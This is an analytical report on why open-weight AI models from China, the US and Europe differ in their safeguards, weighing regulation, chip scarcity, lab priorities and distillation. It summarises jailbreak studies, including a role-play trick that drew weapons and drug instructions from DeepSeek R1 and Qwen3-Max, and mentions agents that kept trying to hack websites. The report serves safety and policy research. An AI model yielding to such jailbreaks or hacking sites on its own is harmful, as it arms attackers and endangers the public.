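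Under Article 17, providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. Article 21 mostly leaves penalties to existing laws. Where those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can warn a provider, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

Scholars disagree about how much power the filing process gives the regulator. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* cites Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports lawyers saying that many companies now merely register their assessments with local CAC offices. It also cites Matt Sheehan, who describes officials withholding acceptance until a model's safety satisfied them. In 2023, at least, the regulator held up much of the industry. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast episode about a trip in July 2026,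 recounts that companies with chatbots ready to launch had to wait about six months while officials wrote standards. The episode also describes weekly and sometimes daily contact between companies and CAC, but it doesn't name its sources for either account.

A national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025 explains how to test a service. It is formally voluntary, but its introduction says it supports filing. According to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, a model must meet CAC's standards before it can legally launch in China.

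CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation of the standard, lists 31 risks. Eight concern "core socialist values", nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations and seven concern the rights of others. The last two concern inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The list does not explicitly include hacking or biological weapons, though broad entries such as promoting terrorism or endangering national security could cover some requests about them.

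| What the developer tests | How | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers to risky questions | At least 1,000 questions, checked by people and again by software | At least 90% free of the 31 risks |
| Questions it should refuse | At least 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions it should answer | At least 300 questions | At most 5% refused |
| Defences against malicious inputs | Review of documents and logs | None |

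Developers write their own questions, but the set of questions to refuse must contain at least 500, with at least 20 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups. Terrorism and extremism could therefore account for as few as 20 questions. A model that answered all 20 and refused the other 480 would pass with a refusal rate of 96%.

### How service rules reach downloaded weights

The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public there. A company in Lyon that downloads GLM-5.3 and runs it for French customers therefore has no obligations to CAC under the Measures, while a company in Shanghai that builds a public chatbot on the same weights has to comply.

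The rules can still shape the weights, because most Chinese labs that publish models also run services in China. Article 14 requires providers that discover illegal content to correct the problem through measures such as further training. The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output before any other processing, so, as written, it doesn't let a developer reach the 90% mark by adding a filter that removes bad answers afterwards. Training separate models for Chinese users and for download would be expensive, so a lab has good reason to publish weights that already reflect the political training.

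The China Media Project found a likely example in 2025. A set of sample questions marketed as a supplement to the standard treats Uyghur cultural preservation as a threat to national unity. When the China Media Project asked DeepSeek R1-0528 for exchange programmes in this field, the model recommended none and praised the government's work for ethnic cultures. The request went through OpenRouter rather than DeepSeek's own service, so the response probably came from the model's weights.

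### China's 2026 proposals on open release

Chinese legal scholars have proposed rules for the weights themselves. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes one plan that would allow basic models to be published after filing, require security assessments for frontier models and keep the most sensitive technology largely closed. Another scholar proposes banning the release of weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find software flaws. None of these proposals had become law by August.

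Officials had chances to intervene. In July, Shen (2026) quoted Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, who thought China might block open models once they became nearly as risky as Anthropic's Mythos. GLM-5.3 then roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, but its weights still became public.

The commerce ministry proposed a more direct control on 16 October 2026. Its draft would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to help find software flaws, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026). It isn't clear whether either category would include a general-purpose model that can build exploits.

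The draft is otherwise fairly lenient towards open models. Open release would qualify for automatic licences, and the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately, before the rules were final. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing, according to a state-affiliated account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Registration lets the government look at a release, but nothing in the reported proposals requires a model to refuse any request.

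DeepSeek has since gone further than these rules. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a company policy of 3 December that requires separate approval for publishing a model's weights, even if the model is already approved for online use. DeepSeek will test each model without its filters for hacking, chemical and biological dangers, manipulation and loss of control. If a model matches the leading closed models in any of these areas, DeepSeek will publish its weights only if an analysis shows a safety margin. The policy sets no fixed numerical limits, and it came too late to affect any of the models tested so far.

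### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open models are exempt from the first two duties if the weights are public and the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model.

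A model can lose this exemption if its licence includes commercial restrictions. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports that Moonshot and Alibaba now seek a share of the revenue from companies that host their models. Models released on those terms may not qualify for the exemption.

The Act's main safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", and open models are not exempt from them. Developers must test these models, including by attacking them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models against theft. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which lists hacking and biological weapons among the risks to consider. European law therefore covers dangers that the Chinese standard doesn't name, although it sets no required refusal rate.

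A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common estimate of the total is six times the number of parameters active at once, multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

V3's training compute was about a third of the threshold. V3 is the basis for V3.1, which did badly in both CAISI's and Cisco's tests. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, but until it does, a capable model with weak safeguards can avoid the safety duties because it took little compute to train.

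These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate models and order a developer to withdraw one. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Withdrawal would have little effect on copies that people have already downloaded. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 would mainly delay separate rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and would not change the dates for general-purpose models.

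### State laws in the United States

Congress has passed no general law on the safety of frontier models. Cheung and Wang write that the US government has no legal means to control published weights. An export rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences for the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published ones. The government rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect.

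The most relevant state law is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU threshold. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law applies to open models too, but it doesn't require any model to pass a safety test. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027.

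A large company such as Meta therefore has to explain how it manages the most serious risks of a sufficiently large model, while a small American startup may have almost no specific duties. Neither has to make its model refuse harmful requests.

### Testing what regulation predicts

If regulation explains the differences, Chinese models should be strictest about the political subjects on China's list, and they are. Chinese and American models differ far more clearly in political slant than in resistance to jailbreaks, and Chinese models refuse many more requests when the requests concern China.

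The standard may also help explain why many Chinese models now repeat official positions instead of refusing. A model may refuse at most 5% of a set of questions it should answer, which must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". Its answers must still avoid harming the national image. The easiest way to meet both requirements is to answer with the official view. DeepSeek is an exception, because it still often refuses political questions even though it helped draft the standard.

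Labs under the same rules also differ more than a simple legal explanation would suggest. In InfoOps Bench, GLM-5.2 wrote nearly all the requested posts criticising China, while DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote few of them. *Red Lines* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, says that alignment with the Chinese Communist Party is deepening "with every new model", which is hard to reconcile with these results. The law may set a minimum that some labs far exceed, or some labs may rely more on filters that aren't part of the download.

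The standard's 95% pass mark may also have influenced how models respond to plain requests. Four of the six Chinese models in ELBench roughly reached that mark, but the other two fell far short, and ELBench isn't the official test.

The evidence for the regulatory explanation is less clear on hacking and biology. Chinese models are much less consistent here than on politics, as the explanation predicts. But American open-weight models varied almost as widely on harmful biology requests. Labs can also choose to be careful without a legal requirement, and GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests even though no specific rule required it to.

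Chinese officials are aware of the weakness. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking. *AI Safety in China #26* describes a state-backed testing institution adding frontier risks to its safety benchmark. If CAC set a pass mark for safeguards against hacking and all Chinese labs then improved theirs, that would be much better evidence that regulation explains their behaviour than anything available now.

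European models don't show the better behaviour one might expect from EU rules. Mistral Large-2 was the easiest model to jailbreak in Cisco's study, but it came out before the duties applied, and Mistral has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance. Mistral Large 3 is harder to reconcile with the regulatory explanation, because it came out in December 2025, when the duties already applied, and refused almost none of the harmful biology requests in RefusalBench. However, the Commission couldn't yet issue fines, and the safety duties would not have applied if the model was below the systemic-risk threshold.

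Mistral Large 4 came out after enforcement began, and Mistral reports that it refuses nearly all malicious hacking requests. One would expect that improvement if the rules worked. But Kimi K3 did almost as well in Mistral's test, so the result hardly shows a European advantage.

The Act may also be a poor basis for predicting such an advantage, because it covers Chinese and American models sold in Europe too. If it worked perfectly, models from all three places would improve, and the differences between them might not change.

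### The China Media Project's puzzle

In late 2025 the China Media Project asked why China, which has so many AI rules, produces models that are so easy to jailbreak. Using an old role-play trick in English, the project got DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to give instructions for making fentanyl, anthrax and explosives. OpenAI had blocked the same trick long before and closed the project's accounts after one attempt.

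Alex Colville, who wrote the article, blames the government's priorities. He argues that Beijing sees AI mainly as a source of national strength, and that companies and provincial governments put growth ahead of safety, as they once put it ahead of environmental rules. CSET similarly doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the national standard when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

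Weak enforcement can't be the whole explanation, because the same government delayed chatbot launches for months in 2023. An article in Lawfare describes registration as a condition of market entry that selects for companies willing to follow state content and security standards. The regulator seems able to enforce the rules it cares about most.

The content of the rules explains more. The national standard sets pass marks for how models respond to test questions, but it checks defences against malicious inputs by reviewing documents and logs. It also requires models to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously seek illegal content, and to answer all others. A developer could meet these requirements by training a model to recognise alarming wording, which jailbreaks avoid. A model can therefore comply with the standard and still be easy to jailbreak.

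The focus on services is a weaker explanation. It could account for poor safeguards in downloaded weights, but the China Media Project also tested DeepSeek on the company's own website, and Qwen3-Max is a closed model. If those services had filters, they didn't stop these requests. Perhaps the companies aimed their filters mainly at political content or at Chinese-language users.

Officials may also think that open models pose little danger to China itself. Webster argues that they are probably confident in their control of the domestic internet and expect the Americans to encounter new dangers first. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that few people have the computing power to run the largest models at a threatening scale. The Cognitive Revolution adds that the authorities could make Chinese hosts remove a dangerous model. Other countries cannot count on such a removal, so a model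 whose release Beijing considers manageable may stay available there permanently.

The puzzle also depends on comparing Chinese models with OpenAI's, which are among the hardest to jailbreak. The contrast between heavily regulated Chinese labs and lightly regulated American ones would look much smaller if the China Media Project had compared them with Grok or Gemini instead, which FAR.AI jailbroke easily.

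### Too few countries and overlapping dates

There are only three main legal systems to compare, and nearly all the European test results come from Mistral's models. Chinese labs are subject to the same law, but they also share a language, many sources of training data and limited access to advanced chips. Testing more models from the same labs wouldn't separate the law's effect from the effects of these other factors.

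The dates don't provide a clean comparison either. The technical document behind China's national standard appeared in February 2024, 21 months before the standard took effect, so labs had time to prepare. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax also helped draft it, so some requirements may describe what companies were already doing. Pan and Xu's before-and-after comparison can't establish what the Interim Measures changed, because ChatGLM is its only early Chinese model.

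The start of EU enforcement in August 2026 allows a better test of whether regulation explains the differences. A tester could run the same private questions on models that each lab released before and after that date, including some below the systemic-risk threshold. If refusals of hacking and biology requests rose mainly in the models that the safety duties cover, regulation would be a likely cause. If they rose equally in the others, the improvement would more likely come from better training methods or a general change in what labs consider acceptable.

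## Compute scarcity and lab priorities as explanations

Chinese labs work under the same national rules but release models with very different safeguards, so regulation can't be the whole explanation. The differences might also come from each lab's resources or priorities.

### The compute argument

The case that some labs can't afford better safeguards has three steps:

1. US export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese labs can get.
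2. The labs use most of those chips to train new models and serve existing ones, because that keeps them competitive.
3. Safety training and testing also need chips but don't make a model more capable, so they lose out.

If this is right, DeepSeek's models were easy to jailbreak because the company couldn't spare the chips to make them more resistant, whatever its intentions.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives a reason to take the argument seriously. It compares a country short of chips to a manufacturer with few factories, which can still make a good product but has little room to try new ones. Even American companies have used only a fraction of their computing power to train their best models, so Chinese labs can train competitive ones. But they have less computing power left for serving users and running experiments. Much safety research consists of experiments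 that never become a product, so it might well be cut back first.

The evidence is good for the first step, reasonable for the second and thin for the third.

### How short of chips the labs are

Nathan Lambert visited most of the leading Chinese labs in spring 2026, and his Interconnects newsletter post *Notes from inside China's AI labs* describes "desperation for more Nvidia chips", which the labs prefer for training. Researchers spoke well of Huawei's chips for serving users, so the shortage is less severe for that use. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* also finds that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia. US controls on chipmaking equipment make it more expensive for China to produce its own chips in large numbers.

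The export controls haven't kept all restricted chips out of China, though. According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up there. As part of their evidence, they note that China records server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Some of that gap has legitimate causes, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it first ships them, and the figures include ordinary servers. But Nanos and colleagues calculate that servers shipped through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, a price they say only AI hardware explains. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip trade. They don't break down the chip total by lab.

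Chinese companies have also used Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for large amounts of such computing. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people who say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. Z.ai had hoped to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, by the end of the year, but one person said the rule could delay it until early 2027 or later.

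These reports describe slower releases but don't mention cuts to safety work, which a lab would be unlikely to publicise. The rule also came too late to explain any of the test results so far, because the Chinese models that testers attacked were released before it.

### What safety testing costs

The third step works only if safety uses enough chips for a shortage to matter. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 blog post from Astral Codex Ten, roughly estimates the cost of testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities. It puts the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do such tests, at $5 million and $15 million, and assumes that a large company would pay $25 million for the same work. It puts the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-6 at $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most 0.1%. The post reports that people at AI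 labs considered 1% more realistic, because most of the cost comes from staff, complexity and delay.

These are guesses about one of the richest American labs, and they cover testing but not safety training. A smaller lab would pay more relative to its training costs, since the cost of testing doesn't shrink in proportion to the model. If a lab spent $250 million on training, the same $25 million of testing would add 10% to that cost.

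But a lab can find out that its model is easy to jailbreak without a $25 million programme. Cisco's single-turn test used 1,024 prompts per model, a trivial number for a company that serves the public. The simulated network attack that UK AISI ran on GLM-5.2 cost about $46 per attempt. Chinese labs already do this kind of testing on other subjects, because the national standard for AI services calls for large sets of test questions, mostly about political and social content. They could add a thousand questions about malware.

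The cost of safety training is harder to estimate, and chips may not be the largest part of it, because people have to write good examples and check the model's answers. Lambert reports in Interconnects that Chinese labs found the data sold by outside suppliers relatively poor, so their own researchers spent a lot of time building training material. ByteDance and Alibaba are big enough to have in-house labelling teams. Lambert was writing about training data in general, but the same problem would affect safety data, and more Nvidia chips wouldn't solve it.

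Delay may be the largest burden of safety work. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety work. For a lab that releases a major model every six months, two weeks is about 8% of the cycle, far more than the blog's 1%. But delay is a burden wherever labs compete, so it can't by itself explain why Chinese models would be worse than American ones.

Apart from the cost of testing, scarcity could still weaken safeguards because extended reasoning and filters use computing power every time someone sends a message. In Cisco's tests, switching on extended reasoning was associated with a large drop in successful attacks on one Grok model. A lab short of chips might limit reasoning or omit a filter on its own service. This wouldn't affect people who run downloaded weights, since they pay for their own computing and choose their own settings.

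### Testing the compute argument

Having plenty of chips doesn't guarantee strong safeguards. Meta had ample computing power, yet Llama 3.3 was as easy to jailbreak over several turns as Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Google is among the companies spending most on data centres, but Gemini 3 Pro was one of the weakest closed models in Cisco's second study. A chip shortage could still weaken safeguards at other labs, since labs can release weak models for different reasons.

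Comparing labs within China tests that more directly. Z.ai faces the same export controls as DeepSeek, but attackers succeeded far less often against GLM-4.5-Air than against DeepSeek V3.1. GLM-5.2 also resisted attacks better than DeepSeek's newer model in CAISI's tests. However, Z.ai might have had more chips to spare than DeepSeek, even under the same controls.

That objection doesn't work for Alibaba, which Lambert describes as an incumbent with substantial resources. Qwen3-32B did much worse than GLM-4.5-Air under multi-turn attack, and a later Qwen model refused fewer harmful biology requests than GLM-5. If compute scarcity explained these results, the Qwen models should have done better than the GLM models. The sample is small, with only two or three models per company. Alibaba might also have put less effort into these releases than into its closed models, but that would be an explanation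 based on priorities.

DeepSeek also improved faster than one would expect if a shortage of chips were the obstacle. Concordia AI found the August 2026 version of V4 Pro substantially safer than the April version. A lab's chip supply is unlikely to change much in four months, but the lab has ample time to change its training data.

Mistral's results fit the compute argument, but they fit other explanations just as well. Mistral is a much smaller company than Google or Meta, and its models have done badly in most independent tests.

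The only direct testimony for the third step comes from Moonshot, and it is ambiguous. *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, published in the China Media Project newsletter Lingua Sinica, describes nine days of visits in May 2026. Technicians at Moonshot called AI safety research "overrated" and saw little need to study the dangers of superintelligence, given the company's limited computing power. They may have meant that Moonshot had too few chips to do the research, or that it had too few to build a superintelligence and so had no such dangers to study. Either way, their remarks are weak evidence about jailbreaks, which affect today's models.

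Lingua Sinica found that every lab on the trip tended to put off dealing with problems, including labs with significant computing resources. This is evidence against scarcity as the main cause. The labs still paid some attention to safety. One developer's team had built its own safety framework for AI agents, drawing on METR's work, because the agents kept trying to hack websites. Researchers at several labs said they cared about practical problems like this one and not about distant risks.

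All of this comes from a few employees at each company, who knew they were talking to foreign visitors and, as the newsletter warns, wanted to make a good impression. But calling safety research "overrated" would not help them do that, so the remark was probably sincere.

Scarcity may also affect priorities. A lab that is behind because it lacks chips may hurry to catch up and skip anything that slows it down, including safety work. Export controls would then affect safety by putting pressure on managers rather than by leaving too few chips for safety work. In that case, more chips might do little for safety unless the pressure also eased.

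### What labs publish about safety

The argument from lab priorities is simpler. Making a model hard to misuse takes effort, and managers at different labs devote different amounts of effort to it, even when the labs are in the same country and have similar resources. Most of the evidence for this comes from what the labs publish.

Chang and colleagues compared their attack results with the labs' own technical reports. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft described steps to make malicious fine-tuning less likely. Z.ai (then called Zhipu) reported results on safety benchmarks and admitted "room for improvement" on some of them. According to Chang and colleagues, the reports from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't mention safety or security. The researchers infer that labs which emphasised capability and left safety to others produced models that were easier to attack in conversation.

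Publication is rare among Chinese labs in general. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found:

| Safety disclosure | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A published result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
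| Such a result available by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The 9 are among the 31. Another 13 releases apparently had some disclosure, but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to a specific model.

The companies averaged 95 releases each, so many of the 857 were probably minor versions or small models, which labs anywhere might release without a safety report. The count also leaves out American and European labs, so it doesn't show that Chinese labs publish less than others. Because the published figures aren't broken down by company, they can't show whether labs that disclose more release safer models.

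Companies may have run tests that they didn't publish, as SemiAnalysis acknowledges. In China they almost certainly did, because many providers have to carry out a security assessment. That assessment mostly concerns content, though, and not help with hacking or biological weapons.

DeepSeek shows how hard it is to interpret a lab's silence about safety testing. *The problem with DeepSeek*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, notes that it was unclear whether the company had tested V3.2 for safety. The article says the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, but argues that labs should test before release anyway. V3.2 later refused only about 1% of the harmful biology requests in RefusalBench. DeepSeek may never have run such a test, or it may have run one and released the model anyway because it considered the risk low.

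### The Future of Life Institute's grades

For the Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Besides publication, the indicators include internal testing, outside testing, whistleblower protection and plans for controlling very advanced AI.

Seven of the nine companies also had an open-weight model in Cisco's 2025 study. The last column ranks those models by how well they resisted multi-turn attacks, with 1 the most resistant.

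| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Cisco rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | B− | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | B− | 1 |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D+ | 6 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D−) | F | D | 3 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 (D−) | F | D | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D− | 4 |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | D− | 7 |

Anthropic got the highest overall score, 2.66, and xAI failed along with DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute calls inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one", but the scores still divide partly by country, because the four companies with the highest grades are all American.

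The panel described Z.ai as "more transparent than its Chinese peers" and credited it with some safety research built into its products. Z.ai was the only Chinese company that answered the institute's survey, and answering counts towards the information-sharing grade, so some of this transparency may only reflect its willingness to respond. The panel also gave Z.ai almost the same overall score as Alibaba, whose model did far worse in Cisco's test.

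The institute writes that the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely reflect Chinese regulation and not "independent safety leadership". If so, the ratings are a poor measure of what those companies would do voluntarily. But regulation can't explain why Z.ai scored higher than DeepSeek, since both are subject to it.

### Leaving safety to the deployer

Some labs think that whoever deploys a model should decide what it may do, so few built-in refusals aren't necessarily a sign of neglect. Chang and colleagues report Meta's statement that developers are "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case". They similarly describe Mistral as shipping capable models with light safety features and leaving the defences to the deployer. Mistral's products fit that description, since it stated openly that Mistral Large-2 had no moderation mechanisms, and deployers write their own rules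 for its Shieldstral filter.

There is a reasonable case for leaving refusals to the deployer. A security company needs a model that will analyse malware, and a school needs one that won't explain how to write it. A lab can't satisfy both with one set of trained refusals, and the deployer usually knows the users better. On this view, a high attack success rate for the bare weights describes a product to which the deployer has not yet added safeguards.

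The argument works for companies that want to protect their customers from accidents, but not for deliberate misuse, because the attacker is then the deployer and will set no controls. Trained refusals may at least stop people who lack the skill or patience to remove them.

Safety work may also be left undone if a small firm assumes that a famous lab has made its model safe, while the lab assumes that the firm will add a filter.

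The Future of Life Institute suggests that a division of labour is not the full explanation in Mistral's case. It says that Mistral's leadership "consistently downplays" the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismisses them. But Mistral may be changing its approach. It now advertises how often Mistral Large 4 refuses malicious hacking requests, and the downloadable model itself makes those refusals.

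### Whether "lab priorities" explains anything

Explaining a model's safety by its lab's priorities is circular if the only evidence for those priorities is the model's safety. For example, one might infer from GLM-4.5-Air's resistance to attacks that Z.ai cares about safety, then use that concern to explain the resistance. This reasoning would fit any result, since if Llama had done well and GLM badly, one could say just as confidently that Meta cares more.

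Lab priorities are an even weaker explanation when one lab's models behave differently from each other, as Google's Gemma and Gemini did in Cisco's tests. If priorities can vary by company, model and month, the explanation no longer predicts anything, so it doesn't help to say that Google had different priorities for each product.

To avoid circular reasoning, a measure of a lab's priorities has to come from something other than how its models behave. A first attempt is to check whether the lab's technical report discusses safety. In Cisco's multi-turn test, attacks succeeded 51% of the time on average against models from the five labs whose reports discussed safety, and 86% against models from the three whose reports didn't. If three of the eight models were picked at random, the chance of an average at least that high would be 3 in 56. The reports therefore predicted the results better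 than chance probably would.

This evidence is limited for several reasons. Chang and colleagues presumably knew the attack results when they described the reports, which may have affected how they read them. For DeepSeek V3.1, they cite the report on the earlier V3. The group that discussed safety includes all four American labs, so the comparison is still partly between countries. Meta also discussed safety, but its model still did badly, which doesn't fit the pattern.

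The Future of Life Institute's grades are a second attempt at measuring lab priorities. Across the seven companies in the table, higher overall scores went with better Cisco ranks (rank correlation 0.71). Shuffling the ranks at random would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about 9% of the time. But the overall score partly reflects the models' behaviour, because nine of its indicators concern current harms and several of those are safety benchmark results.

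The information-sharing grade is a cleaner measure because it includes no model test results. It covers such things as whether a company publishes its system prompts, signs voluntary commitments and reports incidents. Its rank correlation with Cisco's results is only slightly lower, at 0.66. A company's conduct therefore does seem to be associated with how well its models resist attack, which supports the lab-priorities explanation. The support is modest, because there are only seven companies, and the experts who graded them did so more than half a year after Cisco published its tests and may well have known the companies' reputations.

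A better measure would record what labs put into safety. It could include the number of people working on safety, their share of the computing power, the tests a lab ran before release, and whether a bad result ever delayed a launch. Most labs don't publish this information, but outsiders can find some evidence of it. Wu, Denain and Ho, in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings*, used advertisements from six Chinese companies to infer the labs' strategies and constraints. Researchers could use the same method to compare the share of each lab's vacancies that are for safety work. Advertisements show whom a company wants to hire, not what the new staff end up doing, but they are dated and public, and labs don't write them to influence a safety ranking.

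Someone could then predict which labs' next models will resist attacks best and have a tester who hasn't seen the predictions run the attacks. DeepSeek's new policy of testing models without filters before publishing their weights offers a similar test. If the policy reflects a real change in priorities, DeepSeek's next open-weight models should resist attacks better than V4 Pro did. If they don't, either the policy didn't work or it was mostly for show.

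Visitors' impressions of company culture are another independent source, but they haven't predicted much so far. Lingua Sinica suggests that culture explains why labs differ in political control. It describes Z.ai and Moonshot as informal start-ups whose models discuss sensitive subjects more willingly than those of Alibaba, a large bureaucracy, and DeepSeek, which came under closer attention after China's leaders endorsed it. The newsletter presents this as a hypothesis that needs more research. The willingness of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to criticise China fits the hypothesis, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 doesn't, because it declined most of InfoOps Bench's requests for posts critical of China.

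Interconnects describes a culture that the Chinese labs share. Many core contributors are students, and few of the researchers Lambert met had developed views on the social risks of AI, since they saw their job as building the best model. This culture might help to explain a difference between China and the United States, but because the labs share it, it can't explain the differences between Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

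### Distillation as a rival explanation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a more capable one. It is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. According to The Business Times, efforts by OpenAI and Anthropic to prevent it have slowed Chinese labs. One unnamed person said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had contributed to GLM-5.5's delay, which suggests that Z.ai had been relying on it. Z.ai didn't immediately respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

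Distillation might explain why a model can be very capable and still have weak safeguards. Suppose a lab asks Claude for 100,000 solutions to programming problems and trains its own model on them. The new model gets better at programming but learns nothing about refusing, because none of the requests were harmful. This way, the lab benefits from Anthropic's capability research without benefiting from its safety research. None of the studies of refusals and jailbreaks has tested this hypothesis.

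Distillation could also pass on Claude's refusals, which end up in the training data if the lab's questions include harmful ones. The new model wouldn't have had the training that makes Claude resist jailbreaks, and it could learn nothing from the filters around Claude except that some requests fail. It might therefore refuse openly harmful requests but comply when they are reworded, as several Chinese models do. But many models that nobody has accused of distillation also behave this way.

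Distillation could lead to either few refusals or many, depending on which outputs a lab collected. Labs don't publish that information, so the distillation hypothesis is as hard to disprove as the "lab priorities" explanation.

The simple claim that distillation makes models easy to jailbreak looks doubtful. If the report about GLM-5.5 is right, Z.ai relies on distillation enough for its loss to delay a flagship model. Yet its models have resisted attacks better than DeepSeek's and Alibaba's in several tests. To defend the claim, one would have to show that Z.ai distilled less than those companies or added more safety training afterwards, and the second explanation would again depend on the lab's priorities.

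The evidence that political attitudes can spread this way is somewhat better. Aleph Alpha attributed the party line in Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2 to examples generated with Chinese models, but this explanation is untested. If it is correct, comparisons by developer origin will link some behaviour to the wrong country.

An experiment could show whether distillation in particular weakens a model's safeguards or whether any further training does. Researchers could make two copies of an open-weight model, training one on a closed model's answers to harmless programming problems and the other on human-written answers to the same problems. They could then run the same jailbreaks on the original and both copies. If both copies became easier to jailbreak than the original by the same amount, the cause would be further training in general. If the copy trained on the closed model's answers became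 noticeably easier to jailbreak than the other copy, the cause would be distillation.

The effects of the US chip rule, the tougher measures against distillation and DeepSeek's new release policy will be hard to separate, because all three arrived within a short time in late 2026. If GLM-5.5 appears in 2027 with weaker safeguards than GLM-5.2, the cause may be a shortage of chips at Z.ai, less access to other models' answers, or haste after the company missed its release date.
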